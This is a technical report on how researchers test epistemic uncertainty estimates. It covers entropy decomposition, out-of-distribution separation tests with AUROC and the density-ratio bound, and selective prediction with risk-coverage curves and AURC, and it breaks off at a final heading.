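# Testing epistemic uncertainty estimates by how well they serve a task

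## What epistemic uncertainty is and why it cannot be checked directly

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome, and it remains even with unlimited data. The total uncertainty of the model's final prediction contains both. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to risk analysis and reliability engineering. Machine-learning researchers took it up in the 2010s.

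Most of the models at issue are classifiers, which take an input, such as an X-ray of a wrist, and give each possible label a probability. If there are two labels and a classifier gives "needs a cast" a probability of 0.5, it is as uncertain as it can be, but the number alone doesn't show why. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates two sources of uncertainty with a coin and a foreign word. The best forecast for a fair coin toss is 0.5 for heads, and a record of a thousand earlier tosses would not improve it. Someone who knows no Swahili and has to guess whether "kichwa" means head or tail will also put 0.5 on each answer, but they could learn from a dictionary that it means head. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, and the uncertainty about the word is epistemic.

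The source of the uncertainty makes no difference to someone who must answer immediately, because the same odds lead to the same decision. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that it starts to matter when a person can decline to answer, delay the decision or gather more information. For example, a hospital that pays doctors to label extra scans would waste the money on scans that are ambiguous to everyone.

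The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. Suppose two classes of object overlap on the only feature a dataset records, such as weight. More examples will not separate them, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But adding a second feature, such as height, may separate them completely. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) therefore treat the split as a modeling convention rather than a property of the data. Even with the features fixed, the definition fits awkwardly when the chosen family of models cannot represent the true pattern, since more examples will not close the gap. Hüllermeier and Waegeman still count this uncertainty as epistemic, because it comes from ignorance about which kind of model to use.

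### Several predictions for one input

An ordinary network gives one set of probabilities per input, which isn't enough to tell whether its uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome or from the model's lack of knowledge. The common methods therefore produce several predictions for the same input and measure how much they differ. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Training data update the prior to a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. Each set of weights drawn from the posterior gives its own prediction, and the model's prediction is the average of these. Practitioners approximate the posterior because they can compute it exactly only for the simplest networks.

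Monte Carlo dropout approximates the posterior with little computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in a network at each step, and *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that it can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. In practice, the user leaves dropout on after training and runs the same input through the network many times, with different units off on each pass. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) averaged 100 such passes. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) did without the posterior. It trained the same network several times, five by default, with different random starting weights and the data in a different order, and averaged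 the resulting probabilities. Ideally, the copies disagree only where the training data do not settle the answer. A deep ensemble of five takes five times as much computation to train as one network, but Gillis and Trappenberg still rate the method as the gold standard.

### Dividing the entropy

To turn a set of predictions into numbers, researchers usually use Shannon entropy. For a prediction p that gives label k the probability pₖ, the entropy is

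H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

and the unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability, and 1 bit when two labels have 0.5 each. Now take M models with predictions p₁ to p_M for one input, and call their average p̄. Then

H(p̄) = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M) + mutual information

The left side is total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right. The remainder is the mutual information, the most common epistemic score. It measures how much, on average, the label of this input would reveal about which model is right. It is never negative and is zero only when all the models give the same probabilities. Depeweg and colleagues (2017) worked out such a split for Bayesian neural networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive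 Learning*. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) preferred the mutual information to the entropy of the averaged prediction because that entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

Suppose two models each assign probabilities to two labels. If both give the first label a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If one model gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average and the total stay the same, but each model's prediction is fairly confident. Its entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits are mutual information. The table adds two further cases.

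| Probabilities for the first label | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The bottom row shows a weakness of mutual information, which is zero whenever the two models agree, even if both are wrong. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced this failure in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They trained an ensemble on a large sample from a process whose probabilities varied slowly in some places and quickly in others. The members converged on a fit that missed the true probabilities in one region, yet they disagreed little there.

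Epistemic uncertainty is also supposed to be what more data would remove, but the mutual information is calculated entirely from the current models. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) conclude that the mutual information only estimates the reducible uncertainty. They checked it in simulations simple enough to work out the effect of unlimited data exactly. The estimate could be far off with few training examples, which is when people most want it, and it improved as the number of examples grew.

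### The missing answer key

Checking an estimate normally means comparing it with the right value. For epistemic uncertainty, the right value depends on the true label probabilities for each input, and a dataset almost never contains them. It contains one label per input, a single draw from those probabilities.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) explains the difficulty with the X-ray case. Take all the scans to which a model gives a 50% chance of needing a cast. If every one of these scans is truly ambiguous, the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If half of them plainly need a cast and half plainly do not, but the model cannot distinguish the two groups, the uncertainty is all epistemic. With one label per scan, the data look the same in both cases because half the labels are "cast" and half are "no cast".

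The standard measures of a classifier cannot check its epistemic uncertainty, because all of them compare the averaged prediction with the label. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the most probable label is correct. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. A model is calibrated if, for example, the outcome happens about 70% of the time among inputs with a predicted probability of 70%. Suppose two ensembles, each with two models, predict whether a cast is needed for each of 1,000 scans, and 500 turn out to need one. In the first ensemble both models give 0.5 for every scan, while in the second one model gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.1. Both ensembles average 0.5, so both have a log-likelihood of −1 bit per scan and are perfectly calibrated. Their accuracy is also the same if they break ties in the same way. Any score that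 uses only the average and the label will be equal for the two ensembles, even though the mutual information is 0 for every scan in the first and 0.53 bits in the second.

Johnson and colleagues state that, without assumptions about the true process, it is in general impossible to tell from single pairs of input and label how close a model is to the true probabilities. For the same reason, Paplhám and colleagues note, ordinary datasets cannot be used to compute a model's regret, which is its expected loss beyond that of the best possible predictor. Even a principled method may not produce a meaningful number. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* that, for ensembles, Bayesian networks and their rivals, whether a measure of disagreement captures epistemic uncertainty is a separate question from how the method arrives at it.

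A second label for each input helps separate ambiguity in the input from the model's own ignorance. If two doctors read each scan independently, they will disagree about half the time when the scans are ambiguous, and never when each scan is clear to a doctor. But datasets with repeated labels are scarce, and they cannot exist for some outcomes. Ahdritz and colleagues observe that a patient's outcome, recovery or not, happens only once.

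Epistemic uncertainty is defined as the reducible part of uncertainty, so another possible check is to gather more data and measure how far the uncertainty falls. Bickford Smith and colleagues find that the word "reducible" does not specify this check fully, because the result depends on which data one gathers and how the model learns from them. The full reducible part is how far the uncertainty would fall after training on infinitely many examples, which no experiment can supply.

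### The UCI benchmarks

For some years researchers compared uncertainty methods mainly on small regression problems, in which the model predicts a number instead of a label. The datasets came from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), and covered topics such as Boston house prices, the strength of concrete and the hydrodynamics of yachts. José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams used this setup in 2015, and many later papers copied it. The scores were the root mean squared error, which gives the typical size of an error, and the log-likelihood, which researchers used to judge the quality of the uncertainty estimates. The log-likelihood penalizes a model for being confidently wrong, but it is computed from the averaged prediction, so it evaluates total uncertainty and doesn't test how much of that uncertainty is epistemic.

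Critics at the time mostly had other complaints. Filos and colleagues objected to the small scale of the UCI benchmarks. The datasets had a few hundred or a few thousand examples and between 4 and 16 input features, and the usual network had one layer of 50 units. Deep learning has its successes on large, complicated inputs such as images, where methods that did well on UCI problems could be useless. For example, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally demanding way of sampling from the posterior, ranked near the top among neural-network methods in one survey of UCI results but does not scale to large datasets.

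Filos and colleagues also suspected that researchers had tuned their methods to the benchmark until the uncertainty estimates "overfitted" it, citing a change in the rankings when they used retinal scans instead. The same survey, which Thang Bui and colleagues published in 2016, gave mean-field variational inference (a Bayesian approximation that treats every weight as independent) an average rank of 7.5, and Monte Carlo dropout 12.1, second to last. On the retinal scans, dropout ranked higher. Other UCI results, reprinted in the paper by Filos and colleagues, weaken this evidence. They compare the two methods with deep ensembles, and mean-field variational inference has the worst log-likelihood of the three on seven of nine datasets. So at least one set of UCI results already agreed with the retinal scans. The complaint about scale does not depend on the change in rankings.

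Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, had already found that some researchers trained their own models until performance stopped improving but compared them with published baselines trained for only 40 passes through the data. When Mukhoti and colleagues gave Monte Carlo dropout 4,000 passes, its error fell from 1.11 to 0.70 on the yacht data and from 1.66 to 1.08 on a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings. Careful tuning lowered the second figure to 0.54. Under equal conditions, they judged dropout better than three of the four newer methods they examined and a close second to the fourth, so several claims of progress had depended on the unequal training.

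The case for dropping UCI altogether is weaker. The thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a regression model can be wrong by any amount, whereas one wrong label is usually about as bad as another. Testing only image classifiers would never reveal the very large errors that regression allows.

### Two indirect kinds of test

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues noted in 2016 that the true uncertainty is usually unavailable, so they checked calibration and whether their ensembles became more uncertain on inputs from a different dataset. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, a comparative study from 2026, also cites the lack of a true value as the reason for judging epistemic estimates by practical tasks.

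One kind of test relies on distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a model trained on one clinic's scans faces a shift when another clinic sends images from a different camera. Most papers call this kind of test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and this report calls it a separation test. It mixes held-out inputs that resemble the training data with inputs from a second dataset, then checks whether the uncertainty score is higher on the second dataset. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) justify the test in *probly* by describing an input from an unseen distribution as the prototypical case of ignorance.

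The result of such a test is usually an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In a separation test, the positives are the inputs from the second dataset. Suppose three of these have uncertainty scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and two ordinary inputs have scores of 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six pairs, only 0.2 and 0.3 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten does not change it. Interpreting an AUROC requires knowing what the positives are. In medical studies of diagnosis, for example, they are the sick patients.

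The other kind of test uses the uncertainty score to make a decision and measures how well the decision turns out. The model may abstain on its most uncertain inputs, in which case a risk-coverage curve shows its error on the rest. It may instead pass those inputs to a doctor, or the score may determine which examples people label next.

Researchers have not agreed on a common procedure for either kind. Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation*, tabulated eight earlier studies and found that they shared no standard set of datasets, tasks and metrics. Hofman and colleagues report that there is still no standard protocol, and that researchers often test methods with the same goal on different tasks, so the methods cannot be compared directly.

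## Separating one dataset from another

### The procedure

*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* presents the separation test as a short algorithm. The researcher labels held-out inputs from the training distribution 0 and inputs from the second dataset 1, then calculates the AUROC of the epistemic scores against these labels. The labels depend only on where an input came from, so whether the model's predictions are correct does not affect the result.

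Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) ran a typical test in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, and tested its uncertainty on three other collections. With an ensemble, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.860 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 other classes), 0.856 on Places365 (scenes) and 0.872 on SVHN (house numbers). So a CIFAR-100 image had a higher score than a CIFAR-10 image in 86% of pairs. They also tried an epistemic score that is zero whenever the models agree on the most probable label. Its AUROC was only 0.76 to 0.78, because it ignores differences in how confident the models are.

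### Near and far datasets

The result depends heavily on the second dataset. Researchers call it "near" if it resembles the training data and "far" if it does not. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, follow the grouping in OpenOOD v1.5, a common benchmark suite. Its main setting is a model trained on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The near datasets are SSB-hard and NINCO. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes SSB-hard as 49,000 photographs from 980 categories of the full ImageNet collection that are not among the 1,000, and NINCO as about 5,900 photographs checked by hand to exclude the training classes. The far datasets include iNaturalist, which has photographs of wild species, and Textures, which has patterns such as stripes.

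Recent results show how much the choice matters. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares many detectors, including the simplest, which flags an image when the network's highest class probability is low, and ViM, which combines the class scores with the network's internal features. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector built on a model that handles both images and text. All three detectors are tested the same way, though none of their scores is epistemic in the sense that mutual information is.

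| Second dataset | Group | Highest class probability | ViM | Image-and-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 0.721 | 0.655 | 0.802 |
| NINCO | near | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.842 |
| iNaturalist | far | 0.884 | 0.896 | 0.997 |
| Textures | far | 0.824 | 0.980 | 0.967 |

The image-and-text detector is almost perfect on wild species but ranks one pair in five wrongly on SSB-hard. The order of the detectors also changes between datasets. ViM is far better than the class probability on Textures and clearly worse on SSB-hard, so either could look better in a paper that reported only one of these datasets. For this reason, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier warn that an AUROC mixes the properties of the uncertainty measure with those of the particular shift.

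### Why separation might validate epistemic uncertainty

The argument for the test is that a model is ignorant of data unlike anything in its training set, and a good epistemic score is high where the model is ignorant, so a good score is higher on the second dataset than on familiar inputs. Many researchers then use the result to judge the score. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), for example, takes strong performance on the test as an indication of a good representation of epistemic uncertainty. Others are more careful. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) describes the link between unfamiliar data and high epistemic uncertainty as a common assumption, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses the test only to compare scores computed from the same posterior.

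Even if every good score separates the two datasets, a useless score may separate them too, so separation doesn't prove that a score is good. Suppose a network was trained on color photographs and the second dataset is MNIST, which contains grayscale images of handwritten digits. A few lines of code can measure how much the red, green and blue values in an image differ, and give a high score to images in which they are equal. If every photograph has some color, the AUROC is 1. But the code never runs the network, so its scores would be the same whether the network had trained on a hundred photographs or a million. The scores therefore cannot measure what the network has yet to learn.

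A detector can separate unfamiliar medical scans from ordinary ones without any information about what a network has learned from its training scans. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) built 13 tests from CT and MRI scans. The unfamiliar scans came from other scanners, patient groups or parts of the body, or had artificial defects. One detector just counts how many points in a scan have each level of brightness and measures how far the counts are from those of the training scans. At a threshold that let through 95% of ordinary scans, it missed 25% of the unfamiliar ones on average and none in several tests. The best of six deep-learning methods missed 31%, and general-purpose methods, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, missed between 59% and 84%. An earlier version of the brightness detector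 came second in one track of a 2022 competition on unfamiliar medical images, according to *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022).

Lee and Kang measured how much a detector can gain by recognizing a particular dataset. They fitted a linear detector to the internal features of ImageNet networks, using half of a second dataset, and tested it on the other half. The average AUROC was 0.989. When they fitted it on several other datasets and tested it on one left out of the fitting, the average was 0.917. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 achieved by a reference score that needed no fitting to unfamiliar data. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) had reported the same pattern years earlier in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. Their classifier, trained to distinguish two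 datasets, was nearly perfect on them, but its accuracy dropped to 68% when a third dataset replaced the second. Most epistemic scores involve no such fitting, so these figures do not mean that their published AUROCs are inflated. Lee and Kang also found no inflation when researchers tune a single constant on a dataset set aside for the purpose. The experiments do show that a detector can reach a very high AUROC without being able to recognize unfamiliar data in general.

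The premise that epistemic uncertainty is high on unfamiliar data also fails in some cases. ImageNet-R contains sketches, paintings and cartoons of objects from ImageNet classes, so the images differ from the training photographs but the labels are still valid. A network that relies on shape could identify every sketch correctly and be justifiably confident, because the shapes have not changed. It would have almost nothing to learn about these inputs, so an accurate epistemic score would be low. If the scores are as low for the sketches as for ordinary photographs, the AUROC is only 0.5. A worse network that could not recognize sketches, and gave them higher epistemic scores as a result, would get a higher AUROC.

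This objection is weaker for the datasets in the table, where the images show things outside the 1,000 classes and any confident label is wrong. But the definition of epistemic uncertainty does not fit these images. It concerns the gap between a model's probabilities and the true probabilities of the labels, and a photograph of something outside the listed classes has no true probabilities over them. More photographs of the listed classes would not supply them.

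Ignorance can also occur within the training distribution. Suppose one wrist scan in a hundred shows a rare bone disease, too few for the model to learn how to read them. A good epistemic score is high for a new scan of this kind. But the scan comes from the same clinic as the training data, so the researcher marks it 0, and its high score counts as an error. The penalty is small, since the AUROC can still reach 0.99 when 1% of familiar inputs score higher than everything in the second dataset. However, the test doesn't penalize a score that is wrongly low for scans showing the rare disease, although a doctor might care about those patients most.

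The remaining premise is that a good score is high where the model is ignorant. This is close to a definition, but the scores in use do not always satisfy it. *Not Just How Much, But Where* cites earlier work showing that ReLU classifiers, a standard type of neural network, can be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. If a network really is ignorant of the second dataset but its epistemic score is low there, a poor AUROC reflects a real fault in the score.

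### The best possible score

The three cases have a common explanation, which becomes clear from working out what score would do best on the test. Let p_id(x) be the probability density of input x in the training distribution and p_ood(x) its density in the second dataset. A detector flags x with probability C(x), which is 0 or 1 if it uses a simple threshold. Two rates describe its performance:

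false-alarm rate = ∫ C(x) p_id(x) dx

detection rate = ∫ C(x) p_ood(x) dx

The aim is to detect as many out-of-distribution inputs as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below a limit α. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, the optimal rule flags x when the density ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x) exceeds a threshold τ, chosen so that the false-alarm rate is exactly α.

The proof is short if we set aside ties at the threshold. Call this rule C\* and take any rival C that respects the limit. Where p_ood(x) is greater than τ p_id(x), C\* flags every input, so C\*(x) is at least C(x). Where it is smaller, C\* flags nothing, so C\*(x) is at most C(x). In both places

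(C\*(x) − C(x)) · (p_ood(x) − τ p_id(x)) ≥ 0

Integrating over all inputs shows that the detection rate of C\* minus that of C is at least τ times the false-alarm rate of C\* minus that of C. The false-alarm rate of C\* is exactly α and that of C is at most α, so neither difference is negative, and no rival detects more than C\*. This holds for every α, and the AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1, so ranking inputs by the density ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

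Paplhám and colleagues use this result to show that separating datasets and measuring reducible error are different tasks. The ratio depends only on the densities of the inputs, not on the labels, the model's predictions or the loss that measures how bad a mistake is. If a hospital kept its scans but used the model to estimate the patient's age instead of whether a cast is needed, the gaps in the model's knowledge would be different, but each scan's ratio would stay the same.

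An invented example with three kinds of wrist scan shows how much the two can differ. The model was trained on scans from one clinic, and the second dataset comes from a clinic that treats more children.

| Kind of scan | Share at the first clinic | Share at the second clinic | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult wrist | 90% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Child's wrist | 9% | 69% | 7.67 |
| Rare bone disease | 1% | 1% | 1.00 |

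If the model reads adults' and children's wrists as well as anyone could and has only the disease left to learn, an accurate epistemic score is high for the disease and equally low for everything else. Its AUROC is exactly 0.5, because the disease is equally common at both clinics. The density ratio reaches an AUROC of about 0.80 by ranking the children's scans highest, even though the model has nothing left to learn about them. If the first clinic then collects a hundred times as many scans, the model can learn to recognize the disease, and its epistemic uncertainty falls toward zero. The density ratio doesn't change, because the shares in the table stay the same.

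Paplhám and colleagues built a less artificial example, a regression problem with one input in which they knew the true curve, the noise and the density of the training data. The best score for separation picked out the inputs where training data were sparse, and these were largely different from the inputs where the fitted curve was wrong, which the best score for regret picked out. Benchmarks show similar disagreement. On one set of images, the rankings of 14 methods by separation and by regret were almost unrelated. In the Shifts benchmark, different scores did best at separation and at detecting errors.

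The density ratio also shows why rarity in the training data is not enough to identify an unfamiliar input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the training inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and the second dataset follows one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is e^(2x−2), which rises steadily with x. The inputs 3 and −3 are equally rare in training, but the ratio is about 55 for the first and 0.0003 for the second, so the best detector treats −3 as one of the most familiar inputs. Flagging inputs that are far from 0 would give an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the ratio. To do better than 0.86, a detector needs information about the second dataset, which a model trained only on the first doesn't have.

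### Uncertainty about the label or about the source

Li and colleagues use the density ratio as part of a broader argument against classifier-based detection. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label to assign, while detection requires the probability that the input came from a different distribution. A classifier can be uncertain about an input from the training distribution or confident about one from a different distribution, and improving the uncertainty estimate does not fix this.

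A classifier can confidently label an unfamiliar input. One trained to distinguish cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a truck from a dog. Li and colleagues trained a small network on the automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it classified many pictures of dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. They then trained a larger network on airplanes, cats and trucks to 95% accuracy. Dogs were again the unfamiliar class, but this time a detector measured how far an image's internal features were from those of the training images. Dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the AUROC was 0.537.

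A familiar input can also have an uncertain label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label would be correct. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and showed that networks are more uncertain about them than about other ImageNet images. But this uncertainty separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

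Larger models reduce these errors without eliminating them. Across 14 pretrained networks and three second datasets, a threshold on the highest class probability that accepted 95% of familiar images missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average. The largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, still missed between 45% and 56%, depending on the dataset. To test how much the features contributed to the problem, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although ordinary detectors have no unfamiliar images to train on. With the largest network's features, even this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. No detector that relies on those features could remove this error, because some unfamiliar images have features indistinguishable from those of familiar ones. Ordinary detectors did worse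 still, largely because they could not identify which features separate the two groups.

Those experiments mostly used scores of total uncertainty. Epistemic scores were designed to avoid the problem with ambiguous photographs, but Li and colleagues argue that these scores don't properly measure unfamiliarity either, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as more training data narrows the posterior over the network's weights. If it were the right measure, no input would be unfamiliar to a network with a large enough training set. They tested this by fitting a Bayesian final layer to features from an ImageNet network, with airplanes, dogs and trucks as the classes. With more training data, the posterior narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching the performance of a single ordinary network.

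This experiment is narrower than the claim it supports. The features were fixed and only one linear layer was uncertain, so enough data would determine its weights. Members of a deep ensemble learn their own features, and may fit the same huge training set yet still disagree about inputs unlike anything in it. The density-ratio argument requires only the weaker claim that the model's epistemic uncertainty depends on how much data it has, while the ratio does not.

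Li and colleagues were criticizing detectors, but their results also matter to anyone who uses detection to judge uncertainty estimates. A network should be uncertain about a photograph that shows both a desk and a keyboard, but that uncertainty lowers its AUROC. AUROC may therefore be poor for an accurate estimate and perfect for code that uses only color.

Training a model to do well on the test can make it less useful. Outlier exposure adds unrelated images to the training set and trains the model to assign equal probability to every label for those images. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images whose labels were still valid.

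### When the test is useful

Separation is still one of the easiest tests to run. It doesn't require retraining the model or having several people label each input. The second dataset needs no labels at all, so any collection of images in the right format will do, and many are public. Because everyone uses the same standard collections, researchers can at least compare a new method with old ones on equal terms. For example, Hofman and colleagues found in *probly* that deep ensembles clearly outperformed a single network on the far ImageNet datasets. Evidential models, which train one network to output a distribution over label probabilities, were among the worst. Theorists had already questioned on other grounds whether evidential models represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully, and this poor result adds some evidence for their doubts.

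Some researchers keep the test and add others. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) acknowledges the objection of Li and colleagues but still reports AUROCs for its method, which predicts a set of possible probability distributions. The paper also checks how often the set contains the true distribution and how large the set has to be. This check is more direct but requires data for which the true distribution is available.

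Some applications need exactly what a separation test measures, which is the strongest reason to run one. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* mentions malicious loan applications and unknown clinical conditions. A hospital may want a person to look at any scan from the wrong part of the body, even if the model's answer happens to be right. Shafaei and colleagues defend this policy in general terms, arguing that the error rate measured on test data predicts performance only for inputs from the same distribution, so there is no evidence about how reliable the model's answer is for any other input. They therefore treat the decision to reject an input as independent of the prediction task.

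If the decision is independent of the prediction, there is no special reason to base it on the predictor's uncertainty. In experiments by Shafaei and colleagues, a detector that compared an image's raw pixels with those of its nearest training image was more accurate on average than a deep ensemble. The best method overall was less than 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A hospital that wants to catch scans of the wrong body part should try a simple method, such as counting brightness levels, before paying to train an ensemble of five networks.

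## Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

A hospital also has to catch the model's mistakes on scans of the right body part. Selective prediction tests for this by having the model abstain on the inputs it is most uncertain about and measuring its errors on the rest. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) points out that most research on detecting unfamiliar images has the stated purpose of catching a classifier's mistakes but tests something else. The paper recommends selective prediction for all such work.

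### Tracing the curve

A selective classifier has two parts. The classifier h predicts a label for each input x, and the selector c decides whether to use the prediction. If c(x) is 1 the system accepts the prediction, and if c(x) is 0 it abstains. The selector usually compares an uncertainty score with a threshold and accepts everything below it. Let ℓ(y, h(x)) be the loss when the true label is y. On n test inputs,

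coverage = (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ)

selective risk = Σ c(xᵢ) ℓ(yᵢ, h(xᵢ)) / Σ c(xᵢ)

With the usual loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the selective risk is the error rate on the accepted inputs. If a person handles the rejected inputs, as when a hospital refers uncertain retinal scans to a doctor, the referral rate is one minus the coverage.

To trace a risk-coverage curve, the researcher sorts the test inputs from most to least certain. The first point on the curve is the selective risk when the system accepts only the most certain prediction. The next is the risk when it accepts the two most certain, and so on until it accepts everything. The last point is the classifier's ordinary error rate, whatever the uncertainty score. A good score keeps the risk low over as much of the curve as possible.

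Anyone who deploys the system has to choose one point on the curve. A procedure from 2017 called selection with guaranteed risk uses held-out data to set the threshold so that the selective risk probably stays below a chosen limit. Jaeger and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100 with a limit of 15% errors. It worked on ordinary test images, but the guarantee began to fail when they corrupted the images, because it depends on new inputs resembling the held-out ones.

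### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should abstain, assuming that each abstention has a fixed cost ε. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate the rule in terms of the expected loss of the prediction for input x:

r(x) = Σ p(y | x) ℓ(y, h(x)), summed over all labels y

Accepting the prediction gives an expected loss of r(x) and abstaining gives a loss of ε, so the best selector abstains when r(x) is greater than ε. The decision on one input does not affect the others, so following this rule on every input gives the lowest possible expected total loss. For example, if a misread scan costs a hospital $1,000 and a doctor's reading costs $100, the hospital should refer to a doctor every scan that the model has more than a 10% chance of misreading.

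The harm of a mistake and the harm of abstaining are often hard to express in the same unit. Franc and colleagues therefore analyze two other versions of the problem. One sets a limit on the selective risk and asks for the highest coverage, and the other sets a minimum coverage and asks for the lowest risk. They prove that both are solved, like Chow's problem, by accepting an input if r(x) is below some threshold and abstaining if it is above. At exactly the threshold, the selector may have to accept some inputs at random to meet the target. For a fixed coverage, a threshold is optimal because if a selector accepts one input and rejects another with a lower expected loss, swapping the two reduces the risk without changing the coverage.

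The same ordering is therefore best at every coverage. A score only has to rank the inputs in the same order as r(x) does, even if it estimates r(x) inaccurately.

### The area under the curve

Researchers usually reduce the curve to one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). It is the average of the selective risks at all coverages, and lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the risk to expect if someone picks the coverage at random. For example, suppose a model makes five predictions that, from most to least certain, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates for the one, two, three, four and five most certain predictions are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the AURC is about 0.20.

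| Predictions accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 2/5 |

The AURC is the average of the last column, about 0.197. A perfect score would rank both errors last, giving risks of 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5 and an AURC of 0.13. This is above zero because the errors still count once the system accepts them. A random order has an expected risk of 2/5 at every coverage, so its expected AURC is 0.40.

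Two variants use these reference values. Excess-AURC subtracts the area of the perfect ordering, which leaves 0.197 − 0.13, or about 0.067. Normalized AURC divides that excess by the gap between the random and perfect orderings:

(0.197 − 0.13) / (0.40 − 0.13) ≈ 0.25

It is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 on average for a random one, so this score removes about three quarters of the avoidable area.

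### Accuracy and ranking

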